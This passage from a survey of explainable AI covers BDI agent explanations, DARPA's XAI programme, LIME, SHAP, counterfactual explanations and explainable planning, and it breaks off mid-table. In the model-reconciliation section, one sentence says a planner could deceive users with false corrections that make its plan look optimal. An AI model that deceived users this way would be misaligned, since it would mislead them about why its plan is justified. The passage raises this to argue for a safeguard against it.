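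### Explaining by beliefs, desires and valuings

The virtual doctor answers in the vocabulary people use about each other. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have this vocabulary built into their programs, which represent what the agent believes, wants and has committed itself to doing. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) adapts tools for debugging such agents so that a robot's ordinary users can question its choices.

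Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how a program can produce the answers. A developer writes the agent's options as a tree, with goals dividing into subgoals and finally actions. In the example the agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs its own staff card or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or it can buy good coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, the program climbs the tree from that action and collects the goals above it (desires), the conditions that made options possible or impossible (beliefs), and the available options that the agent passed over (valuings, meaning preferences). If somebody asks why it fetched its own card *rather than* a colleague's, the program discards whatever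 the two options have in common:

| Reason | Kind | Part of the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

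On 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

The beliefs in such an answer are conditions that the agent's program tested, but the valuings are less reliable. The basic version of the method infers a preference from the choice. If two options were open and the agent took one, the explanation is that it valued that one more. An agent that chose at random would get the same explanation. Developers can avoid this by recording how much the agent values each option and having it choose on that basis. Otherwise, "I preferred it" may describe the behaviour naturally but correspond to nothing in the mechanism. *Ex-Plan*, another method for BDI agents, instead uses the log to find the event that made the alternative impossible. This is more reliable, but it does not help when both options stayed open.

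Preferences are also what people most want explanations to include. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, and to rank five explanations. The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times higher if it included a valuing, or statement of preference (the bus is quickest, and speed matters most to you). Including beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and including desires raised them by 72 per cent. The top-ranked explanation gave beliefs and valuings but left out the goal, perhaps because the goal was obvious.

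*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared three ways of explaining an agent's actions. Thirty people rated explanations of 11 actions by an agent that was cooking pancakes. Ten saw each action explained by the goal it served, ten by the belief that made it possible, and ten by what the agent would do next. Goal explanations were rated slightly higher on average, but with ten people per group, this is weak evidence for any one type. The best type depended on the action, and for some actions people preferred to hear what came next. When participants assembled their own explanations, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. The variation between actions is more useful to designers than the average ratings, since it means that a fixed template will often give the wrong kind of reason.

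Winikoff tested whether explanations help, which neither of those studies did. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Each participant read about three situations involving a pancake robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

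Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. With no explanation, it was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust.

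The result weakens the case for requiring explainability on the grounds that it increases trust. It is less informative about calibration, because Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy and so counts more trust as success. A test of calibration would also need systems that make mistakes.

### Which parts of an agent need explaining

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Explaining* that agents need to explain only what users want explained, which is mostly how the agents interpret what they perceive and how they reason and decide. Users don't ask a robot exactly how it keeps its balance, for example. In the researchers' view, developers should build the capabilities that need explaining from explicit knowledge, but can use machine learning, including language models, for movement, raw perception and other tasks where nobody wants an explanation or where errors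 would not make the agent unreliable.

In their demonstration, two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, look for a set of keys that a man called Danny has lost in his apartment. On-screen panels show what the robots are doing, including the ground vehicle's interpretation of Danny's request and its agenda. Before searching, the vehicle checks three preconditions. It knows what kind of object to look for but not what the keys look like or where Danny last saw them, so it asks. Another panel, labelled as the vehicle's thoughts, shows its reasoning translated into English from a formal language. The panels do not cover how the robots steer through a room, because steering is learned.

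Requiring explanations for only some of an agent's capabilities seems more workable than demanding that the whole agent be explainable or exempting it altogether. But people will also ask about the capabilities that are exempt. If the drone flies over the keys without detecting them, the panels will correctly show that it searched the area and found nothing. Danny will want to know why it missed them, and that depends on the part that the designers chose not to explain. Nirenburg and colleagues also state that generative AI is unexplainable and will remain so, but they do not argue for this prediction in detail. They describe a demonstration and report no test with users.

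*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes a similar division for robots, in which a BDI agent makes the decisions and learned components do narrow jobs such as recognizing objects in images. To manage the many components, the design routes all information through one central part that contains both the decision-maker and the explainer. The explainer can then report that the robot turned because the camera software detected an obstacle, but it can't report why the software detected one.

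### Architectures that include language models

Other recent designs use language models in ways that directly affect explanation. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot controlled by a Soar agent, with a language model that translates between people's words and the agent's symbols. This could save much of the work that Core and colleagues put into their paraphrases. It also adds a source of error, because the language model may mistranslate an accurate record. A fixed template is clumsier but always gives the same sentence for the same record. Work on integrating the agent with the language model was still at an early stage.

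*NL2CA* (2025) uses language models earlier in the process, to write a cognitive architecture's rules from people's descriptions of their own experience, and tests this in driving simulations. An engineer can read the resulting rules and predict what the agent will do, but finding out why a rule is there takes more work. Clancey could spend hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, whereas an engineer here would have to go back to the original description and check whether the rule follows from it. Developers would therefore need to keep each rule with the description it came from.

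*COGENT* (2026) describes a system for simulating how people use software. Its architecture borrows from psychology and builds on earlier language-model agents, with separate modules that notice regions of a screen, retrieve stored knowledge and interpret the situation. The paper defines explainability as later modules using the output of earlier ones in a traceable way, which helps researchers locate faults. If the simulated user clicks the wrong button, a researcher can check whether it failed to notice the right one or noticed it and misunderstood it. But the definition covers only what passes between modules, so a system could satisfy it even if nobody could say why a module produced the output it did. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) takes the same approach to language-model systems generally, and proposes that each layer log details such as which text the model received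 in full and which in summary.

### Architectures meant for general intelligence

Soar's developers have always intended it for more than fighter pilots and robots. Soar's *Introduction* describes it as an architecture for building general intelligent systems, and its aims include handling everything from routine tasks to extremely difficult, open-ended ones. Soar is therefore a useful case for examining how generality affects explanation.

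Generality makes explanation easier in one respect, since part of an explainer can work for every Soar agent. All of them have operators, preferences and impasses, whatever their task. Johnson wrote Debrief so that it would not depend on any particular field, and planned to use it next in an assistant for the operators of NASA's deep-space tracking stations.

But generality also leaves the explainer with less information. Laird points out that Soar has almost no predefined structure for working memory, not even for goals, because a fixed structure might not suit every task. An explainer therefore cannot distinguish goals from bookkeeping until someone specifies which items are which. Debrief needed such a specification for each new agent, along with a list of the decisions worth explaining, and in air combat it covered 66 types of event. The virtual doctor needed 110 prepared questions to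 discuss one negotiation. Developers can do this work when they know the task in advance, but Soar is also meant to learn about all aspects of its tasks, and an agent that did so could acquire goals and concepts that no developer had listed for the explainer.

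## 2016 to 2021: Explanation standards built around learned classifiers

Developers who wanted a Soar agent to explain itself could at least label its goals by hand, but a deep neural network gives them nothing to label. It consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, often millions of them, and a single weight rarely means anything to a person. In the early 2010s these networks began to outperform older programs at tasks such as recognizing images, and people wanted to use them for important decisions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency's call for research proposals, attributes the problem of explanation partly to this success. The early symbolic systems were expensive to build and failed easily outside the situations their designers had planned for, and the learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain.

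### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted people who depend on an AI system to understand it, trust it to the right degree and manage it effectively. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update by the programme's manager, turns this aim into six questions a user might ask the system: why it did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two are about a particular output, and the methods that became standard mostly answer the first.

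The call cites Johnson's work on Debrief and van Lent's on simulated soldiers as forerunners, but it limits the new programme to machine learning because the learned parts of AI systems were the most critical and most opaque. This was a sensible way to spend a research budget. It also meant that a term coined for a game with hand-built soldiers came to refer to research on learned models.

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme had two task areas. In data analytics, a system would pick out events of interest in video, images and text for an intelligence analyst. In autonomy, a system such as a simulated drone would learn by reinforcement how to act over a whole mission. Autonomy was already in the 2016 call, although Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write that DARPA originally focused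 on tasks like classification and broadened its interest later, and Baier and colleagues give a similar account. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list 11 development teams, of which five worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. The emphasis on classifiers therefore owes at least as much to the methods other researchers took up as to what DARPA funded.

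Symbolic planners were mostly outside the programme. A team at the Palo Alto Research Center used a cognitive architecture, ACT-R, but only as part of the system that produced explanations. Neural networks controlled a simulated drone, and a model built in ACT-R related the patterns the networks had learned to symbols a person could use.

### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. That last result is the most encouraging for calibrating trust, but Turek gives no figures for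 it.

The autonomy studies were less encouraging. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 124 people watch an agent play a simple game in which it chose which of four areas its tank would attack. Some participants saw saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution that highlights the parts of the screen the agent focused on. Others saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, both kinds of explanation, or no explanation. Participants predicted what the agent would do before each of 14 decisions, and at the end they described how it worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Predictions were erratic in every group and showed no sign of improving with practice. The reward bars helped people make predictions more than the saliency maps did,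 which suggests that the technique borrowed from classifiers was less useful here.

The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They built another agent that searches ahead through predicted future states, and showed people part of the search. Eleven participants who saw this agent made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, while eleven who saw an agent without such a model made 20. In a later study, Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review to take people step by step through what they expected, what happened and why. Given the same explanations, people who followed this procedure found more of the agent's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms than people who did not.

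Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, another team in the programme, concluded in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that many agents that seem to perform well are too brittle to explain. They also reported that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, can explain any classifier because it only needs to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a classifier that sorts internet postings into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why the classifier labelled one posting "atheism", LIME takes these steps:

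1. It lists the words in the posting, each of which can be present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of copies with random words missing.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple weighted sum to these results, using only a few words, and reports their weights.

LIME selects the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the classifier, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, *π*ₓ weights inputs by their closeness to the posting *x*, and *Ω* penalizes complexity. The user reads *g*, which is supposed to match the classifier only for inputs close to *x*.

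The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on postings held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69 per cent). People with no training in machine learning could usually tell from the explanations which version would do better on the web pages.

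In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the photograph. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, and ten of the students trusted it. After all 27 saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also reduce trust in a good one. The comparison of the two text classifiers is better evidence about calibration.

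### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their method, SHAP, on a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Feature *i* receives the credit

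*φᵢ* = Σ over every *S* ⊆ *F* ∖ {*i*} of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset of *F* without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is how much the expected output changes when *i* also becomes known. The credit is therefore the average change that *i* makes, over every order in which the features could become known.

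Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt, and its output is the probability of approval. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.2. With only the applicant's income known it is 0.5, with only the debt known it is 0.3, and with both it is 0.8. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
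| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The formula credits income with 0.4 and debt with 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 that needed explaining. Income alone adds only 0.3 and debt alone 0.1. The other 0.2 comes from the two together, and the formula splits it equally between them. An applicant who reads that debt contributed 0.2 cannot tell that half of this depended on income.

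Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of adding up credits meets three conditions. The credits and the average output must sum to the actual output. Absent features must receive no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall. LIME's usual weighting can violate these conditions, and Lundberg and Lee derive a weighting that satisfies them.

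The proof does not specify how to calculate *v*(*S*). Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the missing feature might have had. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can combine one applicant's very high income with debts that only much poorer applicants have. The credits may then depend on the model's output for combinations that no real applicant has. Exact calculation is also impractical with many features. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so the software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

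### Counterfactual explanations

Unlike these two methods, a counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant how much more income would have been enough. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The explanation describes a change to some of the inputs, ideally as small as possible, that would have produced a different output if the others had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues proposed this during a dispute over whether European data-protection law contains a right to explanation. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring the company to reveal how its model works.

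Many different changes to an applicant's data would usually have changed the result, and which is smallest depends on how one compares, say, £1,000 of income with a year in the same job. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of comparison to the context and suggest giving people several counterfactuals. A bank that gives only one could truthfully mention income and leave out that a different postcode would also have changed the result.

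### Faithfulness, stability and usefulness

Faithfulness is hard to test on an opaque model because nobody knows which features the model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models they could read, each relying on at most ten features for any one case, and LIME found over 90 per cent of those features. The result is convincing for those models, but LIME is least needed there because people can read them directly. A rival method that removed one feature at a time did badly on decision trees, where removing a single feature often changes nothing, and Debrief had the same weakness.

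A stable method gives similar explanations for the same case each time it runs, and for cases that barely differ. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of a case, so its explanations may not be stable. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to such noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the simple model introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Stability alone is also not worth much, because a program that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable even when income was not the reason.

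Whether an explanation is useful depends on what people can do with it, and their own opinion of its usefulness is a poor guide. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) notes that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems. It recommends tasks that show what a user gets right and wrong about the system, such as drawing a diagram for comparison with an expert's. DARPA's evaluators likewise planned to measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and appropriate trust separately.

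None of these tests covers sufficiency, one of Swartout and Moore's 1993 criteria. Someone testing LIME takes the question as given and checks only the answer.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should use these methods to justify opaque models in high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person affected cannot tell which. Rudin wanted models that are interpretable from the start, such as short lists of rules, and denied that this generally reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features like age and number of previous offences. In one of Rudin's examples, a rule list of a few lines predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary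 tool that American courts use.

DARPA had assumed the opposite in its call, which describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, although Gunning and Aha's graph of it is only notional. The call also names interpretable models as one of three strategies worth funding, and its example is a rule-list method that Rudin helped develop.

The best reply is that for some tasks no interpretable model performs nearly as well. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) acknowledges that a separate explanatory model inherently differs from how the system works, but adds that developers can use one with whatever technique currently performs best. For images that was usually a neural network, and an imperfect explanation was still enough to show that a classifier was relying on snow to identify wolves. Interpretable models can also be hard to follow. Ribeiro and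 colleagues write that nobody can understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected.

Rudin seems right about the hospital's classifier, which uses a few readings that any nurse understands. A developer who prefers an opaque model for that task should have to show that it is more accurate. Rudin's argument is less helpful for planners, whose models people can already read, and for general-purpose agents, which have no interpretable substitute.

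### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

The DARPA programme ended in 2021, before language models became the systems people most wanted explained. LIME and SHAP are still used to explain individual predictions, as they were designed to do. In 2026 Chaduvula and colleagues found that attribution methods ranked features consistently on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means identical rankings), but could not reliably show where an agent's run had gone wrong.

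*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that tools such as LIME blur the distinction between correlation and causation, and may highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the outcome. The second complaint is only partly fair. If a classifier relies on an irrelevant variable, a faithful explanation should highlight it, which is how LIME revealed a classifier's reliance on message headers. The mistake is to treat the explanation as a fact about the world. A high score for blood pressure means that the model's output depends on blood pressure, not that treating it would help the patient.

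### Where the four assumptions come from

The four classifier assumptions are built into how these methods calculate their answers.

LIME switches parts of the input off, SHAP sums over subsets of a list of features, and a counterfactual changes the values of named variables. All three need someone to choose the features beforehand. A poor choice can prevent a useful explanation even for a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", LIME cannot explain this by hiding patches of the picture, because the tone covers all of it. When a system gathers its own inputs, the list of features depends on what the system does. If the ward's logistics agent had not read Friday's email, it might have telephoned the supplier and learned something else, so there is no fixed set of inputs from which to remove the email.

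The credits in the loan example add up because there is one number to divide. When there are several possible labels, LIME explains each separately. For one photograph of a dog with a guitar, it produced different explanations for "electric guitar", "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador". A plan with 40 actions could get 40 explanations in the same way, but together they would not explain the plan as a whole. One could instead divide the credit for a single overall result, such as whether the plan succeeds, but this would not explain why one action had to come before another.

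The methods also run the model many times, 15,000 times per explanation in some of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, on the assumption that it does not change between runs. If the system learns or remembers as it runs, each trial may change the next. Engineers can avoid this by testing a frozen copy, much as Debrief did. Tests on the copy can show why the bank refused a loan last March, but if the bank has since retrained its model, it may again refuse the applicant who now earns £45,000.

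The last assumption is that the question is known in advance. It is the easiest to miss because a method still produces an answer when the assumption is wrong. SHAP always calculates how much each feature contributed to a given output. Baier and colleagues observe that developers of explanations for single decisions tend to take the purpose of explaining as given. Someone who wants to know what a robot was trying to achieve, or why it acted now and not an hour ago, would still get a list of features and might not notice that the list doesn't answer their question.

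## 2017 to 2026: Explaining the plans of symbolic planners

People can read the models that symbolic planners search, but users still ask why a planner produced a particular plan. A small research field, explainable planning, has developed ways of answering that draw little on feature attribution.

### What a planner searches

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to carry a block to another location. The planner's model describes the world with facts that are true or false, such as whether the robot's arm is tucked in. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has a cost and three sets of facts: pre(*a*), the facts it requires; del(*a*), the facts it makes false; and add(*a*), the facts it makes true. The robot can take action *a* in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and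 the next state is then (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost.

This robot may topple over if it moves with its arm stretched out and its torso raised, so moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If all actions are weighted equally, the optimal plan has four: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down.

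Anyone can check a plan this short. But a model with *n* facts has 2ⁿ possible states, which is over a million for 20 facts and over 10³⁰ for 100. Deciding whether such a problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. All known methods need exponential time in the worst case. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) notes that planning is harder still when actions take time (EXPSPACE-complete in the general case). With numerical quantities such as fuel, it becomes undecidable, so no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Someone who has read the whole model may therefore still not know why one plan is better than another. A record of the search would rarely help, since most of it would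 be dead ends.

The user may also have a different model in mind. A person who doesn't know that this robot can topple will expect three actions and wonder why it tucks its arm.

Users' questions can change as they get to know a planner. Krarup and colleagues describe a planner that controlled drilling. At first its users mostly asked about the model, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted the model, they asked more about the purpose of particular actions and about the alternatives.

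### Replanning with the user's alternative

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six "what" and five "how". The researchers sorted 151 of the 168 (90 per cent) into seven types of the form "why A rather than B?" People most often asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out (75 questions). They also asked why the plan used one action rather than another at a certain point (35) and why an action was missing (17). The rest of the 151 were about timing and order.

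This supports Miller's claim that people's "why" questions are contrastive, but the 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the most common type of question, the alternative is just the absence of the action, and almost any question about an action could be put in that form. The result is more useful as a list of the questions an explainer must be able to answer.

Krarup and colleagues answer such a question by making the planner produce the alternative. In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets, and a robot must set up a shelf before anyone can put a pallet on it. The plan takes 20 minutes. Tom sets up shelf 1 in minute 8, although Jerry will not deliver a pallet there until the end. The method has five steps:

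1. **Question.** The user asks why Tom sets up the shelf at that time rather than at least eight minutes later.
2. **Constraint.** The program adds a fact to the model that becomes true only after the delay, and makes it a condition of Tom's setting up that shelf. It also adds to the goal that Tom must have done so.
3. **Replanning.** The same planner solves the altered problem.
4. **Validation.** A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
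5. **Comparison.** The user sees both plans and their costs side by side, with colours marking the actions that the planner has added, removed or moved.

In the new plan, Tom sets up the shelf in minute 17 and then gets in Jerry's way, so Jerry has to wait. The last delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than before, and Tom does nothing else useful with the time it gained. The user can accept this as the answer or add another constraint and ask again.

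If Π is the original problem and φ the constraint, every plan for the new problem Π × φ is also a plan for Π. The explanation can therefore show the user only things the robots could do.

But the comparison justifies the plan without explaining why the planner chose it. It shows that setting up the shelf later would be worse, although the planner may never have considered that option. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly address questions about the planning process. If the planner missed a better plan, the user's question may lead it to find one, and the correct answer to "why not B?" is then that B would have been better.

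The new plan can also mislead. In the example, Jerry spends the first minute setting up a shelf that no pallet is going to. This does not affect the finishing time, because Jerry has to wait for Tom anyway, but a user might think that the later set-up required it. Many planners return a valid plan that is not guaranteed to be the best, so if an alternative is worse, some of the difference may come from poor planning rather than from the user's suggestion. When a user asks why an action is missing, the planner may also insert the action and immediately undo it, which satisfies the constraint but gives the user no useful information. Krarup and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

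They also tested the tool on people in a second, more qualitative study, and report that participants asked a variety of questions and quickly arrived at the plans they wanted. This is evidence that the tool helps people get the plans they want from a planner, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand those plans, since someone can keep adding constraints until a plan looks right without learning why the first one looked wrong.

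### Correcting the user's model

A new plan does not help much if the user is wrong about what the robot can do. Someone who asks the block-carrying robot for a plan without the tucking will learn that there isn't one, but not why. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore explain a plan through what they call model reconciliation, correcting the user's model until the plan is optimal in that model too.

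The user's model of the robot lacks three things: that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The user does know that the robot can tuck its arm and that it can crouch, which lowers the torso. What the user expects depends on which of the missing facts the robot supplies:

| What the robot tells the user | Plan the user now expects | Is the robot's plan optimal in the user's model? |
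|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, it would fail |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck *or* crouch, move, put down | Yes |
| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

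Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *complete* if the plan is optimal in the corrected model. In symbols, *C*(*π*\*, *M̂*) = *C*\*(*M̂*), where *π*\* is the robot's plan, *M̂* is the user's model after the corrections, and *C*\*(*M̂*) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A *minimally complete* explanation is a complete one with the fewest possible corrections. In this example, it has one correction, which adds the condition that moving requires a tucked arm.

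As the third row shows, this explanation stops working if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. The user will then think the robot has forgotten to crouch. An explanation is *monotonic* if it is complete and stays complete whatever other differences the user later learns about. The shortest monotonic explanation has two items, and Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair in the fourth row.

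That pair meets the definition but is an odd explanation. It omits the fact that the arm must be tucked, so the user will think crouching would have done just as well. Another pair, that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso, is equally short and also monotonic, and it explains why the robot should tuck rather than crouch. The definition gives no reason to prefer the second pair, because it only requires the robot's plan to be as good as any other in the user's model, not better than the alternative the user has in mind.

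Finding the shortest explanation takes a lot of computation. With *k* differences between the models, there are 2ᵏ possible corrected models, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues tried the method on standard test problems, simulating users by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the planner's model. On one problem about stacking blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. On another, it took 48 seconds with ten. Some explanations were much shorter than a full list of differences (one or two items out of ten for a simulated rover), but others were hardly shorter (four or five out of five for deliveries).

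The experiments therefore measure computation and do not show whether people understand the explanations. The method also assumes that the robot has the user's model in its own planning language, and that the user can find optimal plans as well as the planner can. Neither assumption holds for a hospital porter, who may accept the correction about the arm and still not see that the four-action plan follows from it. This is more likely with a plan of 40 actions.

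Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model. Without that rule, they note, a planner could deceive the user with corrections that are false according to that model. A false condition could make a plan look optimal just as well as a true one, so a satisfied user might still have been deceived.

A robot can sometimes avoid explaining its plan by choosing one the user already expects, even if it is less efficient. Chakraborti and colleagues call such plans explicable. This would not work here, because the plan the user expects would make the robot fall over.

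### Explaining that no plan exists

Sometimes a planner finds no plan, as when the operating theatre scheduler returned no schedule. One way to explain this is to identify goals that conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, when the cooking and the match both have to happen in the evening.

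The pair {cooking, match} is a *minimal unsolvable subset*, meaning that no plan achieves both goals but each is achievable on its own. It explains why there is no plan. A *minimal correction set* is a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. This case has two, {cooking} and {match}, and each gives a way to get a plan. Every correction set must include at least one goal from each minimal unsolvable subset.

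A planning problem may have exponentially many minimal conflicts and minimal corrections. One problem that Fouilhé and colleagues used had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. A complete list would overwhelm a user, so a person or program has to choose which conflicts to mention, and that choice can steer the user towards giving up one goal rather than another.

Naming a conflict does not prove that it exists. The user has to trust the planner's finding that no plan achieves both goals, and that finding could be wrong because of a bug. A certificate of unsolvability removes the need for this trust. One common kind describes a set of states with three properties:

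- The initial state is in the set.
- No state in the set satisfies the goal.
- Every action that is possible in a state of the set leads to another state in the set.

If all three conditions hold, no sequence of actions leaves the set, so the goal cannot be reached. A separate, much simpler program can check the conditions without repeating the search.

Suppose the block-carrying robot can no longer tuck its arm because the arm's motor is broken. The certificate can be the set of states in which the arm is untucked, the robot is at its starting point, and the block is either there or in the robot's hand. Picking up the block, putting it down and crouching all lead to states in the same set, and the robot cannot move. This certificate fits in one sentence and is also a good explanation.

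Certificates are often much longer. The set has to contain every state the robot can reach, which could be 10³⁰ states or more, and it has a short description only if those states have something simple in common. Some problems probably have no short certificate of any kind, because deciding that a problem has *no* plan is also PSPACE-complete. If every unsolvable problem had a reasonably short certificate that a program could check quickly, this task would belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. NP and PSPACE would then be the same class, and most complexity theorists believe they are different.

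Plans can also be extremely long (the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs needs 1,048,575 moves), but the ones people ask about are usually short enough to check step by step. Even a small scheduling problem, by contrast, can have an enormous number of failed combinations to rule out. A certificate that fills a disk can verify that no plan exists, but it won't help a nurse understand why. Naming two goals that conflict is easier to understand, but the nurse has to trust that the planner is right. A hospital might therefore reasonably want both, the certificate for a checking program and the conflict for the staff.

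### Language models as translators

The planner outputs the conflicts and corrections in formal notation, and users have to phrase their questions in a form it can process. Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether a language model does this translation better than fixed templates. They based the question types on an interview with prospective users at a manufacturing company. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question into one of these types and put the answer into ordinary English, while conventional programs did the planning and found the conflicts.

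They recruited 131 members of the public online and asked them to plan a parent's afternoon, the problem with 19 goals. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find an achievable set worth as many points as possible, with a bonus payment for coming close to the maximum of 27. Neither the planner nor the language model had access to the points. One group of 65 chose from prepared questions and got template answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or pick from questions the language model suggested.

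| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

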